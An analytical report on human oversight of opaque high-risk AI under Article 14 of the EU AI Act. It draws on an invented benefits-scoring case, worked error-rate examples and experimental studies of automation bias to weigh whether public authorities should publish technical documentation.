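# Opaque high-risk AI and human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act: should public authorities publish technical documentation?

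## What Article 14 requires and who sees the documentation

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rearranged those stages. The Act bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which qualify because of their use or because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Critics object that nobody can effectively oversee a black box, and that this matters most where the output changes a person's legal or financial position in ways that are hard to undo.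 Some of them want public authorities to publish a minimum of technical documentation about such systems, or to release it on request.

In an invented case, Ines works part-time and receives housing benefit from her city. The city's benefits agency uses a model, bought from a software company, that scores each recipient every month from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that they no longer qualify. In March Ines scores 87. A caseworker with forty such files that morning sees the score, a red bar and two buttons, one to suspend the payment and one to continue it. He suspends it. Ines falls behind on her rent and loses her flat by autumn. In November the agency finds that she qualified all along and pays her the arrears, but she does not get the flat back.

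The software company is the provider. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, defines a provider as whoever builds or commissions an AI system and then, under its own name, supplies it to others or starts using it. The agency is the deployer, the body that uses the system under its own authority. The caseworker is the overseer, this report's term for the natural person "to whom human oversight is assigned" under the Act. Ines is the affected person. If the city's own IT department had built the model, the agency would have been both provider and deployer, with the duties of each.

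### How a system becomes high-risk

Two routes lead into the high-risk category. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the product laws in Annex I demand a check by a third party. Article 6(2) covers systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Decisions about a person's money or legal status mostly fall under Annex III. The limits of each use matter, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) fill in several of them:

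- **Benefits.** Systems that public authorities, or firms acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Unemployment, sickness and housing benefits all count. Tax remission does not.
- **Credit.** Systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit score, except for detecting financial fraud. A credit agency's model counts even if a different company, say a landlord or phone operator, makes the decision.
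- **Insurance.** Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance fall outside.
- **Jobs.** Recruitment and selection, and decisions on promotion, dismissal, working terms, task allocation by personal traits, and performance.
- **Migration.** Among other uses, systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and related complaints.
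- **Justice.** Systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution.

Article 14 can apply only if a system is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission points out in the general part of the draft that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A simple program that adds up points according to fixed rules may therefore stop someone's benefit without being subject to Article 14.

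Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown by the instructions, sales material and technical documentation read together. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service has little effect if the provider's examples promote those uses. A benefits agency that turns a general-purpose system into an eligibility checker can itself become the provider, because changing the intended purpose in that way shifts the provider's duties to the agency.

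Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns without displacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. The European Commission reads the exemption narrowly. A tool that summarises medical reports can qualify if the caseworker must still review the relevant information in them, but a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim cannot, because its answers influence the decision. A provider also cannot gain the exemption by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses the combined configuration.

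The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. The model that scored Ines does this, so it is high-risk.

### An overseer who cannot overturn the output

A provider cannot turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, and so it "has no effect on the classification". Ines's caseworker could have chosen differently, but the classification would be the same if the software had suspended her payment automatically and only shown him the result, or if his manager had forbidden him to depart from any score above 80.

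In its passages on human involvement, benefits and credit, the Commission has no separate rule for an overseer who is formally in charge but unable to overturn the output. It hardly needs one there, because even the presence of a capable reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even though a caseworker takes over afterwards, because the flag alone can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* draws the same conclusion about hiring systems whose output heavily influences which candidates advance, even when recruiters remain formally responsible.

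Human review does count when a provider claims one of the exemptions in Article 6(3), because the type and degree of human involvement can help to show that the system performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one, or only improves work a person has already completed. The tool that summarises medical reports qualifies partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information before deciding. For the exemption covering systems that detect deviations from past decisions, the provider must ensure "proper" human review before the output replaces or influences a completed assessment. The Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive, so review by someone with no power to change the result would be unlikely to qualify.

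The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only classification, so they leave open whether having a powerless overseer breaches Article 14. The Commission has announced separate guidelines on how to comply with the requirements.

The guidelines are also still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The Commission's service desk gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* mentions no formal adoption date, while the compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even if adopted, the guidelines would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

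### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) sets out the basic duty that providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including the interface, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them during use. The paragraph does not qualify the word "effectively", and critics of opaque systems base much of their case on that word.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This includes risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions for the benefits model call for an individual check of every file, a caseworker who confirms forty scores in a morning without opening the files is arguably misusing the model in a foreseeable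 way.

**Paragraph 3** requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that withholds the score until the caseworker has recorded their own view. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a cap on the number of files per day. The paragraph does not require a human decision in every individual case.

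**Paragraph 4** is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that it enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
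3. interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation or halt it safely through a "stop" button or similar procedure.

For Ines, the third and fourth abilities matter most, and an opaque model affects them differently. The caseworker can easily override the score by pressing a button, but he has no reason to do so, because he cannot see what produced the 87 and so cannot tell whether it is sound or mistaken.

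The third ability should supply that reason, but the text supports two readings of it. On a thin reading, the caseworker interprets the score correctly if he knows what 87 measures, how often the model errs at that level, and for which groups it errs more. On a thick reading, he must also be able to find out why Ines scored 87, perhaps because of a changed address or a month of irregular pay. A provider with decent test results can meet the thin reading with almost any model. The thick reading would rule out some models, or at least their use for decisions like this one.

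The wording offers support for both readings. "Available" suggests that a provider need not invent interpretation tools that do not exist, and "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities, so a provider can argue that the burden of explaining each score would outweigh the benefit. But proportionality can also require more oversight. Paragraph 3 makes oversight commensurate with risk, so a system that can lead to people losing their homes needs more of it than one that sorts incoming mail. The unqualified "effectively" in paragraph 1 must also be given some effect. The thick reading seems better for decisions that are hard to reverse, but no court could yet have settled the point, because the rules do not apply until December 2027.

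Even on its most generous reading, paragraph 4 only obliges the provider to enable overseers to check, question and override the system's output. Whether they do so depends on their workload, habits and employer, and experiments on human overseers give reasons for caution about assuming that they will.

**Paragraph 5** adds a stricter check for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 does not require a second person for any other system, including the scoring systems listed above, although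 a wrong benefit score and a wrong face match can do comparable damage.

For regulated products, the July 2026 amendment also lets the Commission limit the application of Article 14, among other provisions, where product law already gives equal or better protection. This power does not extend to systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III, such as those used for benefits and credit scoring.

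### What the deployer must do

Article 14 binds the system's provider. Under Article 26, the agency that deploys the system must use it according to the instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 26's requirement of "authority" closes part of the gap that Article 14 leaves. If a manager forbids caseworkers to depart from scores above 80, the provider may have met its obligations by supplying a working override button, but the agency has assigned oversight to people without the authority to exercise it. "Support" is vaguer, though it is hard to see how a caseworker who must review forty files in a morning has enough of it. The agency will answer that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources and activities, and the article sets no minimum time per file.

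Article 4 sets a separate, general duty that is weaker than Article 26's competence requirement for overseers. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff. Since the European Union rewrote the article in July 2026, they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

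Article 26(11) applies to Ines. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in making decisions about natural persons to inform those persons that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system. A recital adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose and the type of decision. The provision does not require the agency to give Ines the score, the factors behind it or the model's error rate. Some affected persons can obtain an explanation afterwards under Article 86. Employers must inform workers and their representatives earlier, before they put a high-risk system into service in the workplace.

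### Who receives which document

The provider writes two main documents, for different readers. The technical documentation under Article 11 is the file that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV sets its minimum content, and anyone who wanted to understand what happened to Ines would find much of it useful. It includes:

- the general logic of the system, the key design choices and the assumptions behind them;
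- what the provider designed the system to optimise for, and the relevance of its different parameters;
- the origin, selection and labelling of the training data;
- the test procedures and signed test reports, with measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impact;
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it will be used, and foreseeable unintended outcomes;
- an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for.

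Source code is not on the list. Small and medium-sized companies may supply the listed elements in simplified form. The July amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", the next size class up, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes.

The instructions for use under Article 13, which go to the deployer, are less detailed than the technical documentation. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and known limitations, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and the oversight measures. Several of the items most relevant to opacity are conditional. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". So the caseworker's employer may receive a good explanation of how to operate the model but a rather poor one of why it produces its scores.

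Logs are the third kind of record. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. Ines learned the truth about her March score in November, after that minimum period had ended.

| Record | Who produces or keeps it | Who receives it under these articles | The public or Ines? |
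|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | National authorities; notified bodies, where one takes part | No |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | No |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Authorities, on a reasoned request | No |
| Notice of use (Article 26) | Deployer | Affected person | Ines only, and only the fact of use |

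Some of this material becomes public because providers must enter certain information in an EU database, including the instructions for use for many systems. The database does not include the Annex IV file.

The table mentions notified bodies, which are independent organisations that a state has designated to check conformity, but they do not assess the benefits model. For Annex III systems other than biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The European Union confirms in a recital to the July amendment that the designation codes for Annex III systems currently cover only biometrics. The software company may therefore hold the technical file on the benefits model for years without anyone outside reading it, until a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, has reason to request it.

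Article 11 does not require the provider to give its technical documentation to the customer. A public authority that bought its system may therefore not have the documentation it would be asked to publish. It would have to secure a copy, and the right to release it, when it signs the contract.

### What a document can cure

How much publication would help depends on why a system is opaque. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes in 2016, and they often occur together.

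Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. The company withholds which data it used and how the model performed in tests to protect its business, or the agency withholds this information because it fears claimants will game the system. Disclosure is enough to remedy this. If the test reports show that the model errs twice as often for people with irregular working hours, releasing them gives Ines a new argument.

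Lack of skill is harder to remedy. Ines might understand none of the Annex IV file even if she had all of it, and the same may be true of the caseworker. A plain-language document helps a little, and training helps the caseworker. For Ines, a more realistic remedy is someone who can read the file on her behalf, such as a welfare advice centre, a journalist or a court-appointed expert. Publication lets those people read the file, but it does not ensure that Ines has one of them to help her.

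Documentation cannot remove the opacity that comes from a model's complexity. A model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even its developers cannot trace for a single case, so the company may be unable to document why Ines scored 87. On its overview page, *AI Act*, the European Commission acknowledges that it is "often not possible to find out why" an AI system reached a decision, which can make it difficult to assess whether someone was treated unfairly, for example when applying for a public benefit.

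Documentation of a complex model can still reveal its error rate, the choice of training data, and whether the provider tested a simpler model that a caseworker could have followed. Those facts help in judging whether the agency should have bought the system. But Article 14 concerns the caseworker's oversight of the system, and those facts do not show the caseworker whether a particular score is wrong.

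### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties described so far do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing delays with technical standards and national authorities. Both dates are fixed. According to Paul Weiss, legislators dropped a mechanism in the Commission's proposal that would have linked the start to the readiness of standards.

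Older systems get more time to comply, some indefinitely. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before a cut-off date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. The European Commission still gave that cut-off as 2 August 2026 in its May draft. The July amendment describes the grace period as covering systems placed on the market before the relevant provisions apply, which suggests a cut-off of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

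A recital to the original Act equates a "significant change" in substance with a "substantial modification", which means a change that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and affects compliance, or one that alters the intended purpose. Turning the eligibility model into a tool for ranking job-seekers would qualify, but changing the colours on the caseworker's screen would not. Yearly retraining on fresh data is harder to classify, because an older system never had an initial conformity assessment to compare the change with.

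The European Union also clarified that the grace period applies to a system's type and model. If the provider lawfully sold one copy before the cut-off, it may keep selling copies without new certification as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring model in 2029 that Article 14 does not cover.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the systems have changed. If Ines's agency started using its model in 2025 and does not change it, the agency has until then to comply. If it launches a new model in January 2028, the duties apply from the first day. Components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, which are listed in Annex X and used largely for borders and migration, have until 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

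It is uncertain whether providers will have a technical standard for oversight by December 2027. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply once the standard has been published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

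Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute published on 7 August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments open until 7 October. An earlier entry at ISS, the Serbian standards institute, shows that prEN 18229-1 previously covered human oversight together with logging and transparency. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

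The table of contents from DIN follows Article 14 closely. It has headings for testing for automation bias, for support in interpreting outputs, for functions to disregard, override and reverse outputs, and for "overload and conflict". Another heading, "retrospective review measures", indicates that oversight may take place after the output, when a payment may already have stopped. The clauses under these headings are in the draft itself, which is sold from €105.20.

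## How opacity weakens the person who must check the system

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the overseer must have, and an opaque model weakens some more than others. Suppose Ines's caseworker sees the score of 87 but not how the model calculated it.

To understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions, he needs to know how often it errs, for which groups, and what later happened to the people whose payments he suspended. He would spot a crude failure, such as every recipient on one street scoring above 90. But he could work with the model for years without learning that it misreads irregular pay. Opacity only partly explains this, since the agency could send him the outcomes of past cases even if nobody understood the model.

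The second ability, staying aware of automation bias, is possible in theory even when the system is completely opaque, because the provider can put a warning on the screen. But a warning against trusting the model too much does not show the caseworker which of his forty files to distrust. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a list of questions for checking hiring systems against the Act, therefore also covers design, for example whether the interface reveals information in stages or offers several possible outputs instead of a single prediction.

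Interpreting the output suffers most. Even with error rates for scores like 87, he cannot tell what in Ines's file he should look at.

He therefore has no grounds to override the score either, unless he opens the file and assesses her claim from scratch. Doing so is a real safeguard if he has the time, but he is then replacing the score more than checking it.

Of the oversight measures in Article 14, the stop button depends least on understanding individual outputs, because anyone can switch off a system they do not understand. But someone must first know that the system is failing, and a pattern of failure may be visible only across thousands of files.

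### An invented example: 50,000 households

In an invented example, a city runs a fraud model over 50,000 households that receive benefits, of which 1,000 (2%) commit fraud. The model catches 600 of these (60%) and wrongly flags 2,450 of the 49,000 honest households (5%). The caseworkers therefore receive 3,050 flags, about four in five of which are wrong.

The provider could still advertise this model as 94% accurate, because it sorts 47,150 of the 50,000 households correctly. But there are so many honest households that even a small error rate among them produces many more false flags than correct ones. A caseworker who knows only the 94% figure will trust the flags far too much.

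In a hypothetical comparison, one reviewer sees only the flags and unknowingly confirms 90% of the wrong ones, while another sees the reasons for each flag and catches 70% of the errors. We generously assume that both confirm all 600 correct flags.

| | Sees only the flag | Sees the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Honest households flagged | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| Honest households penalised after review | 2,205 | 735 |
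| Fraudulent households penalised | 600 | 600 |
| Share of penalised households that are honest | 79% | 55% |

The second reviewer spares 1,470 honest households, but more than half of the households penalised after that careful review have still done nothing wrong, so the review does not make up for the model's errors. Neither reviewer can catch the 400 fraudulent households that the model never flagged.

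The example assumes that seeing the reasons raises the share of errors caught from 10% to 70%, but the experimental results are less encouraging than the figures in the table.

### How professionals respond to a machine's advice

The study closest to Article 14 comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. For the 2024 conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They trained models to predict who would do well. Then they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one of these "applicants" from each of 12 pairs, with small payments for choosing well.

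One group decided without a model's advice. A second received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. With either model, the professionals could see on screen how each characteristic had counted for or against each applicant. The researchers also warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

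The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. They had favoured women when deciding alone, but with the generic model's advice they favoured men and disadvantaged Italian applicants. Yet they followed neither model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

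That finding suggests that over-trust is not the whole problem, since a model's advice can push people towards discriminatory choices even when they ignore most of it. The study shows that putting reasons on the screen is not enough, but it cannot show how much opacity adds, because no group received the advice without the reasons. In follow-up interviews, participants said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right and wanted guidance on when to override the advice. They also put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

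Hiring experiments in the United States had similar results. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington study in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signalled race. Participants received no advice in the first round. In later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations with no, moderate or severe bias, and their choices mirrored that bias.

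*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, so we cannot tell from it whether the clinicians made more mistakes with the AI than without it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which a risk score failed to make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the score. Reliance also changes over time. The paper cites a study of real judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. Testing overseers in their first week may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will use a system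 in their third year.

### Reasons and evidence

Explanations can make over-reliance worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier experiments in which explaining individual outputs led people to rely more on wrong recommendations. The paper adds that a language model's account of its own reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Researchers writing in *The Parliament Magazine* describe an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked and practising with it for several rounds.

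Explanations help the overseer more when they include something to check. If the screen shows Ines's caseworker that income contributed 34% to her score and her change of address 21%, he has a reason but cannot tell whether it is a good one. If it instead shows him a bank statement from February with an undeclared payment of €900, he can open the statement and see that the payment was a refund from her electricity company.

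Worledge and colleagues tested an assistant of this second kind on debt-collection cases in Los Angeles, where the court grants the creditor a "default judgment" if the debtor does not respond. The assistant checks each legal requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and links every recommendation to quotes and tables in the case file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, in up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They made 62% fewer errors on whether the creditor had proved the balance of the debt.

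The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that unassisted students got right. In the six reviews where the creditor had not properly shown who owned the debt, students caught half of the defects, with or without the assistant.

This is the most encouraging of these results, but the comparison group had no AI. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the cited evidence from the effect of the recommendations, which were more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement. The task also suits citations unusually well, because the file either contains a date of last payment or does not.

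### An override works only before the harm

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by its place in the causal chain. A person can be a "gate", who must act before a decision takes effect, or a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Ines's caseworker was a gate, since the payment would have continued if he had not clicked, but being in this ideal position did not help her. Baum and Laux say the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient, because the person also needs information, capacity and authority.

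They also distinguish review that can still stop a decision from review that comes afterwards. A weekly audit of decisions already in force can improve the system's future behaviour, but it does not undo the decisions being audited. Whether the output has taken effect matters more than how much time has passed. A Friday reviewer could still have saved Ines's flat if the agency delayed all suspensions until the review, but if it suspended payments at once, the harm would already be under way by Friday.

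Correcting an error later does not return the person to where they were. Money is the easiest loss to repay, but a person who loses part of their wages to a wrongly established debt may miss the rent, borrow at a high rate to cover it, and pay fees on both. Refunding the original sum does not cover the interest or the fees. Eviction is harder to reverse, because someone else now lives in the flat. A false default record may lead a landlord to turn down a tenant in May. When the credit agency deletes the entry in November, the landlord does not offer the flat again, and a lender that charged a higher rate in the meantime has no particular reason to reopen the contract.

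For this reason, time to check matters as much as the power to override. In the Los Angeles court, judges have full authority to refuse a default judgment, but the research attorneys who check the files spend about four minutes on each case. In that time they must verify more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages, which leaves under five seconds a page. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 cases in which creditors had requested a default judgment. They found six with defects that should have barred it, and the court had rejected none of them on those grounds. No opaque model was involved, and the evidence was available in the file.

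The research assistants who audited these files took 14.1 minutes per case. If the city in the invented example needed similar times, reviewing its 3,050 flags would take about 203 working hours at four minutes each and about 717 at 14.1 minutes. That difference matters to an agency that buys a model to save staff time, but a reviewer who cannot see why the model flagged a household needs more time for each case.

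### Green's objection and the Act's answer to automation bias

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. In his view, people cannot perform the oversight the policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty and controversial tools by creating a false sense of security and letting vendors and agencies shirk accountability.

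If Ines complained, the software company would answer that its model only makes recommendations and has an override button, and the agency would answer that a trained official decided. Because the official did click the button, the blame would fall on the one person in the chain who could not see inside the model or choose his workload. Without a legal requirement for oversight, someone might have had to defend the model.

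Green would replace this with "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. That justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The first step of Green's argument is too strong if it means that people can never oversee algorithms well. The law students in the debt trial did so reasonably well, and The Parliament Magazine cites British child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. But they had favourable conditions or relevant expertise, and Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases. These counterexamples do not undermine his remedy, because if oversight works in some settings and fails in others,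 there is more reason to ask an agency for evidence about its own.

The AI Act does at least acknowledge the problem, by naming automation bias in Article 14(4)(b). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal norm to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find several faults in how it does so:

- The duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, but many of the causes are in the deployer's hands, including workload, training and the working environment. They argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a matching duty.
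- Providers may treat the duty as a matter of adding a notice. Since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, Laux and Ruschemeier think it should demand measures that actually reduce the bias.
- The Act ignores the opposite error. A provider worried about automation bias might design a system that encourages people to reject good advice, and the affected person can suffer from that too.

Enforcement looks even harder, because a person can agree with a wrong output for many reasons, so a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what the agency told its overseers or check time stamps for signs of inattention. Forty confirmations at ten-second intervals would strongly suggest inattention. The Act's documents and logs can therefore show whether anyone had a fair chance to check the model, even if they don't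 explain how it works. Ines would need someone to obtain these records before the agency deletes them.

### Better design, tested overseers, simpler models

One reply to Green is that most oversight is badly designed and could be improved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight. One person checks individual outputs in real time, another monitors performance across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and a compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. The caseworker would no longer have to notice a failing model from his forty files. The Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), also recommends giving decision-makers clear guidance on when to override the system and access to data on their own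 performance and possible biases.

Such recommendations are sensible, but a given design must be tested to know whether it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained. In an empirical test, overseers use the system for a set period, and the tester measures whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The first reviewer in the invented example would pass the checklist. But if the agency mixed 50 flags it knew were wrong into that reviewer's caseload, the reviewer would confirm about 45 of them.

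In a policy brief, Walter (2023) concludes that human overseers should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Getting that proof would be expensive. Langer and colleagues note that tests require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results may not carry over to other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat tests after updates or staff changes. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using a test where a checklist gives no clear answer. For systems that can stop someone's income, it seems fair to expect a test regardless of the checklist result, because planting fifty files is a small expense compared with the harm of wrongly penalising 2,205 households.

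In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring sheets with a few factors. One of her reasons is that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the overseer cannot tell which those are. If those errors were spread evenly over the city's 3,050 flags, 305 households would be flagged with a false reason attached.

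Rudin argued that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on orderly data with meaningful categories, once someone has prepared the data properly. This was a reply to the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. Most benefit records would fit that description of the data. The claim may not hold for every system, but a provider can test it each time by building both kinds of model.

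Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that many explanation tools cannot reliably detect bias and may give a false assurance that a model is unbiased, which they call "fairwashing". Two of these researchers have used such tools to find bias in opaque models, so the tools have some value for an auditor who knows their limits, but less for a caseworker with six minutes.

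Rudin's proposal would help Ines more than it would make the caseworker pay attention. If her score of 87 came from a sheet with eight factors, a welfare adviser could use the sheet to recompute it and find the wrong entry. But a busy official might still not read it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, discriminatory advice swayed professionals even though they could see exactly how gender affected it.

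### Overseeing a system without understanding it

Opacity does not always defeat oversight, because someone who never understands a single output can still find out that a system is bad. In the invented city, an auditor could, without examining the model, draw 200 flags at random and have investigators look into each household from scratch. About 160 of the flags would be wrong. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is between five and six percentage points, so the auditor could be confident that at least 70% of all flags are wrong. That is ample reason to forbid suspending a payment on the basis of a flag.

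The method works only if the investigators check the facts afresh. The Los Angeles court had rejected none of those 92 requests, so its own records would have given no sign that anything was wrong with them. Worledge and colleagues found the defects because several people independently reviewed every file. Complaints are an equally poor guide, because only 6% of defendants in that court's debt-collection cases respond at all. If an agency measures its error rate by successful appeals, the result will mostly depend on who has the energy to appeal.

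Some questions also have no agreed right answer to check the system against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This shortfall is a warning sign, but the overseer still has to judge whether the selection was unfair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios.

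Ines faces a more basic difficulty, because the sample of 200 has only about a one in fifteen chance of including any particular flagged household. If it misses her, the audit may protect next year's claimants while she loses her flat. If the agency knows that four in five flags are wrong, she benefits somewhat, because a sensible caseworker will then presume that she is honest. This protection weakens as the model improves. If 95% of flags were right, a caseworker who confirmed every one would have an excellent record, but 50 honest households out of every 1,000 flagged would lose their benefits without anyone checking their cases. Bauer similarly argues that people lose the skill to oversee a system precisely when the system is good.

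It helps the individual when the overseer can check a fact without the model. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, gives the example of a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She read the summary, saw that it described something completely different, and kept it from distorting a care plan. She could do this without knowing how a language model works because she knew the case and took the time to read. An overseer can often check eligibility for housing benefit in the same way, since Ines's income and address are matters of record.

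A credit score is a forecast, so no document in the file shows whether an applicant will repay. The bank can measure how often its accepted borrowers default, but not how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In a case study of German lending, HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, concludes that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. But when the score comes without an explanation, the loan officer can only review the same application that the model has already processed, and the applicant cannot point to an error in the prediction without knowing which facts went into it.

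## The Dutch benefits cases: risk scores officials could not explain

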